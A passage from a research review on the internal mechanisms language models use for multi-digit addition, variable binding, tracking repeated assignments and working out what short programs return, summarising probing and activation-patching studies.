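The answers to all these sums fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently, because people's methods also depend on separating the digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Since the model writes the leftmost digit first, it has to anticipate the carries. Wen and colleagues propose that it does so by estimating a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

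$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the hundreds column has Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

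If the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, most errors should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. The best fit was noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 34 per cent of the time when Φ is 1.02, about 2 per cent of the time at 1.10, and almost never at 1.51. Noise like this would also explain the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models, because a column that adds up to 9 or 10 puts Φ close to 1.

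Probes on the final layer support the idea that carries are the weak point. When Wen and colleagues calculated each digit from the probes' readings of the column sum and the carry, 86.7 per cent of digits were right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent. Shifting the final vector towards a higher carry also changed the digit the model wrote, and a smaller shift was enough when Φ was near a whole number. However, these experiments concern the end of the calculation, so they don't identify the heads and MLPs that estimate Φ.

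A transformer can learn to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on multiplication and encodes carries at the spaces in its text. According to the paper, language models differ because ordinary training text never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

### Where the sum takes place

When given `226 - 68 =`, a model seems to calculate the answer at the equals sign, although it already has both numbers when it reaches 68. Using probes, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, from layer 16 onwards. Feucht and colleagues likewise found that Llama brings both numbers to the last position and combines them there.

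The same seems true of sums with three numbers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines a circuit that solves A + B + C in Llama 3 8B. Five attention heads in layers 15 and 16 move information to the last position, where MLPs in later layers process it. Naganna and colleagues, who cite the original work on such circuits, describe the heads as carrying the operands, not partial sums.

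For bare sums, the evidence favours the rival of the improvised-memory hypothesis, in which the last position collects the raw symbols and does all the calculating. Programs could be different, because Naganna and colleagues report that the circuit that carries the operands fails on code and word problems. Starting early on a bare sum also has little benefit, since `* 2` might follow 68 and make an early result of 158 useless.

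A model can use a partial result without writing it out. For example, Haiku completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 normally make it more likely to output 9. When the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate step.

The circuit for adding may also be separate from whatever supplies its inputs. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on modular sums, some with plain numbers and some with variables. Attention fetches the values, and the same MLP then adds them in both cases.

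### Counting characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds when it continues a text with lines of fixed width, such as an old plain-text document. It has to break each line before it gets too long, but it receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up their lengths. If a line begins with tokens of 3, 4, 4 and 3 characters, the running total goes from 3 to 7, 11 and 14. The model has to compare this total with the width of the earlier lines to decide whether another word fits.

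*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how a model decides whether to break a line of text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a point on a curve in its vector space. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve in a series of geometric steps that leads to the decision. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and finds that the skill doesn't depend on size alone.

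Each position has its own running total. Attention heads can gather the lengths of many earlier tokens at once, because the order of the lengths doesn't affect the total. If the model computed each total from the one before, it would run out of layers on a long line.

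## How does a model find the current value of a variable?

Attention has to deliver the right numbers before an MLP can add or double them. For `print(x)` in the example program, the model has to link `x` to 3, later link it to 14, and return 14. Researchers call such a link a binding. A transformer has no memory address for `x`, and the vector at the `3` in `x = 3` is initially the same as the vector for any other 3, so it contains no information about `x`.

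Studies of binding mostly use values that appear in the text, like the 3, rather than values the model has to compute, like the 14. Computing a value is a separate problem from finding one that is already stored somewhere.

### Matching tags

A simple lookup needs only two layers. In the small transformer that *Assign and Add* examines, a head in the first layer copies each variable's name to the position of the number assigned to it. After `x=3`, for example, the position of the `3` holds both the number and the name `x`. A head in the second layer compares the names in a later sum with these stored names and copies the number where they match. *Assign and Add* identifies this second head as an induction head, a common type that finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. But if a program assigns to `x` twice, both numbers are stored with the name `x`, so matching names isn't enough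 to find the current value.

Larger models seem to use more abstract tags as well. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a model adds the same vector, a binding ID, to a name and its value, and a different vector to the next pair. Wu, Geiger and Millière summarise the evidence in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and Llama families, and could transplant them from one task to another. Dai and colleagues later showed that such tags encode order, marking one pair as the first and another as the second.

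*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses activation patching to separate reading the tag from reading the value. In code, the test would compare these two programs:

| Program | Correct output |
|---|---|
| `x = 3; y = 7; print(x)` | 3 |
| `y = 7; x = 3; print(x)` | 3 |

If a head's output encodes that `x` belongs to the first pair, copying that output from the first program into the second should make the model print 7, which is wrong for both programs. In the model studied, two heads in the lowest layer produced most of this effect. A second test swaps the two values to find the heads that fetch the value itself.

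### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how tags could work across a whole text. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, stays next to information that may be useful later, and the other, the pointer, moves to the later position that needs the information. The pointer then becomes part of a query and the address part of a key, and attention fetches the information because the two match. Labeling information in advance helps because the model processes the text before the question that follows it.

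Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 70B with short stories about two characters. In one story, the first character fills a container with beer and the second fills another with coffee. When asked what the second character believes her container holds, the model should answer "coffee". According to the researchers, it does this with two lookbacks. The first uses the character and the container to find a tag that means "the second drink", and the second uses this tag to find the word "coffee".

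They wrote another story in which the same woman comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the vector at the last position of this story into the original story. When they did this above layer 56, the answer changed to tea in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to beer, which is wrong for both stories. That makes sense if the vector contained the tag for "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

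The 80 stories include only ones that the model answered correctly, and each character fills only one container. The result therefore explains how a model can tell two variables apart, but not how it tells a variable's old value from its new one. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) study a case closer to that problem, in which boxes swap their contents. They identify several groups of attention heads that together change which object belongs to which box. To test the groups, they patch in a different binding ID and measure whether attention moves to the positions that carry it.

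### Position, name and direct pointer

Order tags work well for two or three pairs but become unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models supplement them with two other methods. They compared texts in which people love different foods and drinks.

| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
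| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Altered | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The researchers run the model on the altered text and copy the vector at the last position into its run on the original text, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector contains the pair's position (second), the model should answer jam. If it contains the name Ann, the model should answer ale, which Ann loves in the original. If it contains a direct pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer pie. The researchers call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, respectively. If the copied vector has no effect, the answer remains tea.

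All three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups close to the right position, so the model seemed to represent position only roughly.

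Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how much the three mechanisms explain together by building a simple formula that predicts the model's probabilities for each answer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95 in Gemma 2 2B when it included all three mechanisms. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions like "Who loves pie?". Pete comes before the pie in the text, so the vector at his name can't contain anything about it. The model first has to find the pie and get a pointer back to Pete from there. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers patched in a vector for "cod", a word that didn't occur in the original text. The model didn't answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. It did answer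 "cod" when they patched one layer higher, where the vector already held the answer.

In `x = 3`, the name comes before the value, so the model can store the name at the position of the `3`, and the lexical mechanism is enough. But when `x` has two values, the name matches both. The positional mechanism could tell them apart, but it would often be imprecise in a long program. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened too, and the positional mechanism became almost useless for groups in the first half of the list, except the first.

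### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

Programs also assign variables to other variables. After `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, finding the value of `z` means following three links back to the 8. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line that named the variable whose value the model had to find. That variable was one to four links away from its value, and the program included other chains as distractors.

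The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12 per cent right. It then jumped to 56 per cent by using the number in the first or second line, which often worked because long chains tend to start early. Much later it learned to follow the links, and got more than 99.9 per cent right. Holding back a tenth of the combinations of variables and numbers from training made little difference, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

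The model never stopped using the first-line shortcut, though. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, it still did well, except that its accuracy fell sharply when the answer was in the first line.

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to trace how the number moves. They changed the `8` to another digit and copied vectors from the changed run into the original. In programs that the shortcuts couldn't solve, the number moved from the `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, each time in a higher layer. Heads in the top layer then moved it to the end. One head handled both the second and the third link, which suggests that the model represents values in much the same way at each link.

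This is direct evidence for part of the improvised-memory hypothesis. The position of the `b` in `q = b` can't receive information from the final line, so the model looked up the value of `q` before it had any information about whether the final line would use it. It then stored the value there for later positions to retrieve. But this was a small model trained only on this task, and it only copied values rather than computing new ones.

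The evidence is also weaker for the longest chains. In programs with four links, the patching signal disappeared after the second link. Yet the trained model could follow chains of up to 13 links if they didn't start in the first two lines. Thirteen links would be hard to fit into 12 layers if each link took its own layer. The model may combine links before it knows the value, as in the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found for automata, but the patching experiments don't establish this.

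Wu and colleagues also studied how one position stores a name and a number together. They could read the number from 10 directions in the vector and the name from 26. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08 per cent. They conclude that the model uses the residual stream as addressable memory, with the name as the address and the number as the content.

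No single position seems to hold a complete list of the variables. At the ends of lines, where such a list would be most useful, linear probes correctly predicted at most 30.87 per cent of the assigned values, and the full state only 8.90 per cent of the time. A more complex probe might have found more, but the result fits the patching evidence that values stay at separate positions until the model uses them. Wu and colleagues don't discuss what happens when a program assigns to the same variable twice.

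### What a variable is for

Programmers also remember a variable's purpose, such as counting through a loop, adding up a total or keeping the best result so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) labelled variables in 126,926 files of real code using a list of 11 such roles from the psychology of programming. They trained probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes scored a variable with a given role higher than one without it about 91 per cent of the time.

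Names and familiar phrases could explain some of this, since a variable called `total` is probably a total. But replacing the names with neutral ones lowered the score by less than two percentage points. Vasson and colleagues also edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for a classifier that saw only the characters of the code. They still classified about 70 per cent of the edited variables as having the role, so they also relied on other features of the code.

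In one layer, the probes could hardly distinguish original from edited code from the vector at the variable's own name, but they succeeded in 79 to 92 per cent of pairs when they used the vector at the end of the statement. This is because the model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so at the first word of `total = total + x`, it hasn't yet reached the part that makes `total` a running total.

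It is less clear whether models use this information. When Vasson and colleagues added or removed the corresponding directions while a model was writing code, the variables' roles often changed, but the programs often stopped working. Role changes that left a program working weren't clearly more common than with random directions. Knowing that `x` is a running total also isn't enough to determine its current value.

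### Attention as vector algebra

An older theory offers a way to describe binding mathematically. In a vector-symbolic architecture, every name and value is a long random vector. Suppose that all entries are −1 or +1, and that ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. A single vector can then store two variables:

$$m=x\otimes 3+y\otimes 7$$

Multiplying a vector of this kind by itself gives only ones. To look up `x`, one therefore multiplies the whole memory by `x`:

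$$x\otimes m=3+x\otimes y\otimes 7$$

The last term resembles none of the stored values and acts as noise, so the closest match is 3. Adding `x ⊗ 14` without removing `x ⊗ 3` makes the same lookup return the sum of the vectors for 3 and 14, plus noise, with both values equally strong.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets a transformer as an approximate system of this kind. Keys correspond to names, values to stored contents, and the residual stream to the sum of many bindings, while attention does the lookup. Dhayalkar suggests that models confuse variables when the variables' keys are too similar, just as similar vectors interfere in the algebra. The paper interprets known mechanisms and contains no measurements that test this view. Ordinary attention keeps its bindings at separate positions and can give a later one more weight, whereas the algebra above loses the order of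 the two values.

### Interference from earlier values

Brösamle's idealised attention always returns the latest exact match, but ordinary attention has no such rule. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested what happens when the same names are repeatedly given new values. A long text assigned words to 46 categories, such as tools or types of visual art, and updated each category between 3 and 400 times, in mixed order. The models had to give the latest value for every category.

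Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. By 400 updates, accuracy was close to zero for almost all the mid-sized models, while the largest did better. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually many were words that weren't in the text. Telling the models to ignore earlier values hardly helped.

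A longer text might be harder for other reasons, so Wang and Sun kept the length constant and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5 per cent when it had to report all 46. This shows that length alone isn't the cause of the errors. But the number of old values per category stayed the same, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of outdated values.

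Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same kind of text. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94 per cent with three values per category to 3 per cent with 300. Accuracy for the first value was still 96 per cent with 50 values per category, but fell to 25 per cent with 300. People in comparable experiments, by contrast, usually forget the older information more easily.

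Wang and Sun found that larger models resist this interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between size and resistance for the latest value. Chattaraj and Raj think the difference may be partly because they tested more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Wang and Sun suggest that transformers inherently have limited resistance to interference, but newer results make this doubtful. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, Claude 4.5 Opus did almost as well on the latest values as on the first ones. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task with 256 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even with brief written reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. GPT-5 and Gemini may have reasoned at greater length before answering.

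### Why the old value wins

Guo and colleagues use the term "stale binding" for errors in which a model returns an old value of the right variable. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors on a task with repeated assignments, and 331 of them were of this kind. The model was almost perfect on texts of the same length without repeated assignments.

When the model gave an old value, it still had information about the current one but selected the wrong item. In these dialogues, a linear probe on the last layer assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. With randomly shuffled labels, the probability was at most 6.4 per cent.

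Guo and colleagues use a one-layer transformer to explain how this can happen. Many weaker matches can together take attention away from the best one, as in the long texts that Qiao and colleagues considered. Suppose the current value has a scaled score 2 points higher than each old one. It gets 88 per cent of the attention that goes to the variable's values when there is one old value, 48 per cent when there are eight and 10 per cent when there are 64.

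Crowding alone can't explain stale answers. In the case with 64 old values, each gets only 1.4 per cent, so a model that always chooses the likeliest answer would still choose the current one. Such a model would give a stale answer only if an old value scored higher than the current one. Guo and colleagues show that this can happen, because the usual way of encoding positions doesn't guarantee that the more recent of two otherwise equal entries scores higher. Repeating an old value near the question can also increase stale answers. When they took a sentence that explicitly described an old value as outdated and moved it closer to the question, Qwen's rate of stale answers rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no stale answers in either version.

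In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This difference alone doesn't prove that attention caused the errors. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) illustrates this with a task in which models recall which city a person lives in. In Pythia, the heads selected for attending to the right city made the answers worse, and they mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

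Guo and colleagues took parts of successful runs, in which the earlier assignments used other variable names, and substituted them into failed runs. Replacing the keys of the old values, which had matched the question too well, closed 49 per cent of the gap between the failed and successful scores. Replacing the key of the current value made the result worse.

### Correcting the selection

If a model answers wrongly because it selects an old value, shifting its attention to the current one should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 88.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.4 to 81.4 per cent in Mistral 7B. A less flexible version corrected only 13 of 491 of these errors in Qwen2.5-14B. A separate program first had to identify the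 current value, so the method wouldn't help a model that has to identify it alone. Repeating the current value before the question worked better in the Qwen models and Mistral.

The best models still often fail when updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 records of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current contents, and Opus answered 18. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the current contents. The models had to work out each new arrangement from the one before, so their errors may not come from lookup alone.

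Removing old entries from the KV cache would bring a transformer closer to a computer that overwrites its memory, but it can also remove information the model still needs. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested this in eight models by hiding outdated records. The preference for the new value became stronger in all eight, but six lost the ability to give complete answers. In one example, a text gives a duration as 12 hours, then changes it to 18 and says to keep the earlier unit. Hiding the first record removes both the outdated 12 and the word "hours".

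## What happens inside the model as it works out what a program returns?

A model that has fetched the right 3 still has to turn it into 7 and then into 14. When it must answer immediately, it can't write down the 7, so its layers have to update the value. The clearest evidence on how they do this comes from small models trained on a single task, and not all of it applies to general-purpose models.

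### States that the training text never shows

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) asked whether a model can learn what commands do when its training text shows programs' inputs and outputs but not the states in between. They used Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Five commands move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training example gave five starting grids and the resulting grids, followed by the program that connects them. After training on 500,000 examples, a transformer with 350 million parameters wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

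Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's vectors as it wrote, to predict the robot's direction, its distance from the start and whether it faced an obstacle at points in the program that the training text never described. The probes were fairly often correct, and their accuracy rose in the second half of training along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

But the vectors might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn to run them itself. To check this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to read those states from the same vectors. If the vectors held only a list, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

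| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings scored higher every time, so the model's vectors seem to reflect what the commands do. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The reshuffled language is itself more difficult, because every command in it turns or moves the robot, whereas the two marker commands in real Karel change nothing that the probes read. The swap avoids this problem, but its gap shrinks to 1.7 points with the strongest probe. Some shrinkage is expected, since a probe that can work out the real path can also mirror it.

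Recall can't explain the result, because the probes also worked on the states after one to five commands, and no training program had fewer than six. With the strongest probe, accuracy for the robot's position fell from 93.3 per cent after one command to 62.9 per cent after eight, as it would if each step added some error.

In all these tests the model was writing a program to reach a known goal, not running one it had been given. Jin and Rinard came closest to testing execution when they blanked out the resulting grids and gave the model a finished program. Their strongest probe then identified the state after the latest command with 82.5 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was 82.4 per cent with left and right swapped, so the evidence is weakest in the case most like execution. They also didn't alter the vectors to see whether the model's output would change to match. *Latent Programming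 Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used linear probes on language models trained as coding agents and reports that these models also encode representations of programs.

### Combining steps instead of following them

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a model updates a state. They fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models on random lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. At each position, the model had to predict the current order of the objects without writing anything out.

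The obvious method is to apply one rearrangement per layer, but 100 of them won't fit into the 12 layers of the main model. The alternative is the shortcut that Liu and colleagues described in theory, in which the model combines neighbouring steps first. For a list of eight, the last position would work like this:

| Layer | Position it reads | Steps it has then combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 and 8 |
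| 2 | 6 | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 to 8 |

Activation patching can tell the two methods apart. Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a list, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original vectors from the first position up to some later one. They measured how many positions they had to restore to correct the answer. That number grows by one per layer (1, 2, 3, 4) if a model goes step by step, and doubles with each layer (1, 2, 4, 8) if it combines steps. In the trained models, it roughly doubled. Probes could also read the final order of longer lists at deeper layers, with the length growing roughly exponentially.

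Some of the models also computed parity, which is whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. The parity of a whole list depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains. A model can count these in a few layers however long the list is, and knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders. In the models that used this method, probes could read the parity in early layers, and some attention heads attended almost exclusively to odd rearrangements. In the others, probes could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. Models that used parity also got it right on longer lists than they could fully solve, but they generally did worse on long lists than models that only combined steps. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned.

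Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step simulation. They caution that the absence of an algorithm's signature rules the algorithm out, but its presence doesn't prove that the model uses it, and that models may work differently on ordinary language or code. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) counts this kind of combining among the strategies that let transformers succeed despite their difficulty carrying a state forward.

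The result suggests that an improvised working memory may hold combined operations as well as intermediate values. In the table above, position 6 holds the joint effect of steps 5 and 6, which is a rule for reordering the objects rather than an order they were ever in. In the example program, the equivalent would be storing 2*x* + 8 instead of 7, which a probe that detects only values would miss.

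### General models and boxes

Models without special training seem to do less in advance. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Code Llama 13B and two other models texts in which people put objects into seven boxes, remove them or move them, and then asked what one box contains. At the last position, probes identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The contents of a box after each operation also weren't readable at the words describing that operation.

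Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects in parallel at the end, rather than going through the operations layer by layer once it knows the question. If it had worked layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in lower layers than its final contents, and they weren't. When an object is removed, the model tags it, and the tag suppresses that object in the answer, whichever box the question is about. This should cause errors when a second box holds the same kind of object. The researchers confirmed several of the failures expected from such a tag, and cancelling the tag corrected some of them.

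They suspect that their models differ from those of Li, Guo and Andreas because the text names every object that can be the answer, so the model only has to select among words it has seen. The example program requires more than selection, because the model has to produce a 14 that appears nowhere in the program.

### When the answer becomes usable

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied answers that models have to compute. They ran 24,300 short Python programs through sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The programs fall into six families of 4,050, one for each task: passing a value along unchanged, doing arithmetic, choosing a branch, calling nested functions, running a loop, and running the same loop written out line by line. The answer is always a single digit, and each prompt stops just before it.

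After every layer, the researchers examined the vector at the last position in two ways. They trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the vector, which tests whether the answer can be read out at all. They also transplanted the vector into a second run, whose prompt contains the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. This tests whether the model can use the answer without going back to the code. Because the second prompt strongly favours the digit 1 by itself, they subtracted the scores it produces without the transplant.

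Chen, Guo and colleagues use "brewing" to mean the interval between the layer at which the probe is first right and the first layer at which both readings are right. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model they studied most closely, brewing lasted 10.7 layers on average, or about 38 per cent of the model's depth. Across the sixteen models, it took up between 24 and 42 per cent of the depth.

The end of the interval is easier to interpret than its beginning. When the researchers left the code in place but blocked the question from attending to it above a given layer, accuracy varied with depth almost exactly as it did with the transplant. So for programs that reach this point, the last position usually contains the information needed from the code by about the middle layers. The researchers also inserted vectors into another neutral prompt, and those from the first doubly correct layer produced a share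 of right answers 21.2 percentage points higher than those from earlier layers.

The start of the interval may partly reflect guesswork. On average, the probe was first right after only 10 to 19 per cent of the layers, depending on the family. Some digits are more common answers than others, so a probe can be right early by predicting those digits. Requiring the readings to be right for two or three layers in a row left the interval at around 10 layers, but a probe that guesses a common digit at one layer would probably guess it again at the next. If the layers worked through the steps in order, a longer calculation should finish later, but going from two to four arithmetic steps hardly changed when the probe was first right.

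### Four ways for a run to end

Chen, Guo and colleagues sort the runs by what happens after the probe is first right. In a resolved run, the probe and the transplant both give the right answer at the same layer, and the model's final answer is right. In an overprocessed run, they are both right at the same layer, but the model's final answer is wrong. In the other runs, they are never right at the same layer. These runs are misresolved if the transplant settles on a wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers, and unresolved if it doesn't settle. The figures are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and leave out the 0.1 to 5.9 per cent of runs in which the probe was never right.

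| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Branches | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Nested functions | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Loops | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Loops written out | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |

How the model fails depends on what makes the program harder. With four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share of overprocessed runs rose from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent, meaning the model more often had a usable answer and then lost it. With three nested functions instead of one, the share of unresolved runs rose from 19.1 to 57.4 per cent, and the share of resolved runs fell from 61.1 to 2.5 per cent.

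The researchers tested whether overprocessed runs lose a usable answer by taking the vector from the first doubly correct layer and mixing it back in two layers higher, at a weight of 30 per cent. This corrected 47.8 per cent of the answers on average, which suggests that later layers often damage a good answer, although the same treatment also spoiled about 23 per cent of answers that had been right. In a smaller sample, the wrong digit usually overtook the right one within the last six of the 28 layers. For unresolved runs, mixing in the vector from the layer where the probe was first right corrected 22 to 38 per cent, depending on the family.

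Some runs in the other two groups may be mislabelled. Of the 8,255 runs in which the two readings were never right together, 17.7 per cent still ended with the right answer. In those correct runs, the transplant gave the right digit only 28.4 per cent of the time, even after the last layer. No attention remains after that layer, so the transplanted vector should reproduce the model's own answer. The mismatch must therefore come from the scoring, most likely from the subtraction. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest instead that the model needed the code.

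### Loops and the same loops written out

One test program starts with `a = 3` and `b = 4` and runs `a, b = b, a + 1` four times in a loop. The pair goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), and the program returns 5. In the written-out version, the same line appears four times. Qwen resolved 35.5 per cent of the loops but only 28.0 per cent of the written-out versions. A model that executes code step by step should find the written-out version at least as easy, because it doesn't have to count the rounds. The probe first gave the right answer at about the same depth for both, but on the written-out programs the model more often failed to reach the point where it could use the answer.

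A shortcut could explain this. After an even number of rounds *n*, the program returns the starting value of `a` plus *n*/2, which here is 3 + 2. The number of rounds, 4, appears in the loop version, but the model has to count identical lines to get it from the written-out version. Chen, Guo and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They did trace where the loop gains its advantage, using 107 matched pairs of programs that update two variables, as this one does. The two versions looked much alike up to layer 21, after which the loop version increasingly favoured the right answer. Over layers 22 to 27, the MLPs added to this advantage, but attention cancelled about 72 per cent of what they added. Attention cancelled very little at layer 26, which accounted for nearly all of the MLPs' net contribution. Copying the outputs of the MLPs in layers 25 and 26 from a loop run into its written-out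 twin closed 82.6 per cent of the gap in the right answer's score and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying one layer's MLP output from the twin closed 59.8 per cent of the gap, while copying it from an unrelated program closed 29.5 per cent and copying the twin's attention output instead closed 10.9 per cent.

The late MLPs therefore help turn an answer into an output. They probably don't run the loop, since they come near the end of the network and the copied output came from a run with the same answer. This finding is limited to one model and one type of program. In the overprocessed runs, the component that introduced the wrong digit differed between model families.

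### Is this execution?

Asperti and colleagues argue that language models reconstruct a program's state from patterns in code they have seen, rather than simulating its execution. They think this is why models lose track of the state when a program departs from familiar templates. La Malfa and colleagues' results on modified algorithms fit this account. The rearrangement models don't, because random lists have no familiar template and the models learned a method that applies to lists they had never seen. However, these models had trained only on rearrangement for up to 20 passes through the data.

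Part of the disagreement comes from using "execution" to mean either going through the same states as the program or only preserving what every instruction means. A model that turns two statements into 2*x* + 8 skips the intermediate value 7 but gets the right answer for every *x*, much as a compiler may simplify code before it runs. A model that recognises a common kind of snippet and supplies its usual result does neither.

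Different experiments would separate these possibilities. For the example program, they predict the following.

| Test | Step by step | Combining steps | Familiar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the 7 inside the model | Present, in a lower layer than the 14 | Perhaps absent, with a rule such as 2*x* + 8 in its place | Absent, or without effect |
| Replace the 7 with a 9 | Answer becomes 18 | Answer may stay 14 | Answer stays 14 |
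| State in the prompt that `+` means subtract | Answer becomes −2 | Answer becomes −2 | Answer tends to stay 14 |
| Double the number of steps | About twice as many layers needed | About one more layer needed | Depends on how common the program is |

No single row is enough, because an answer that stays at 14 after the replacement could come from a clever combination or from recognition, and only changing the meaning of `+` would distinguish the two. A model may fail that test by losing track of the new rule, so a success is more informative than a failure. The test would also have to use many unfamiliar programs, with loops that no simple formula can replace.

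Li, Guo and Andreas come closest to completing the last row, for models trained on one task. Jin and Rinard's probes are relevant to the first row but not the second. The brewing study looked only for the final answer, and only at the last position, so it can't show whether the model represented an intermediate 7 anywhere before reaching 14. None of these studies replaced an intermediate value in a general-purpose model while it was running ordinary code.

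## Do models use empty positions as scratch space?

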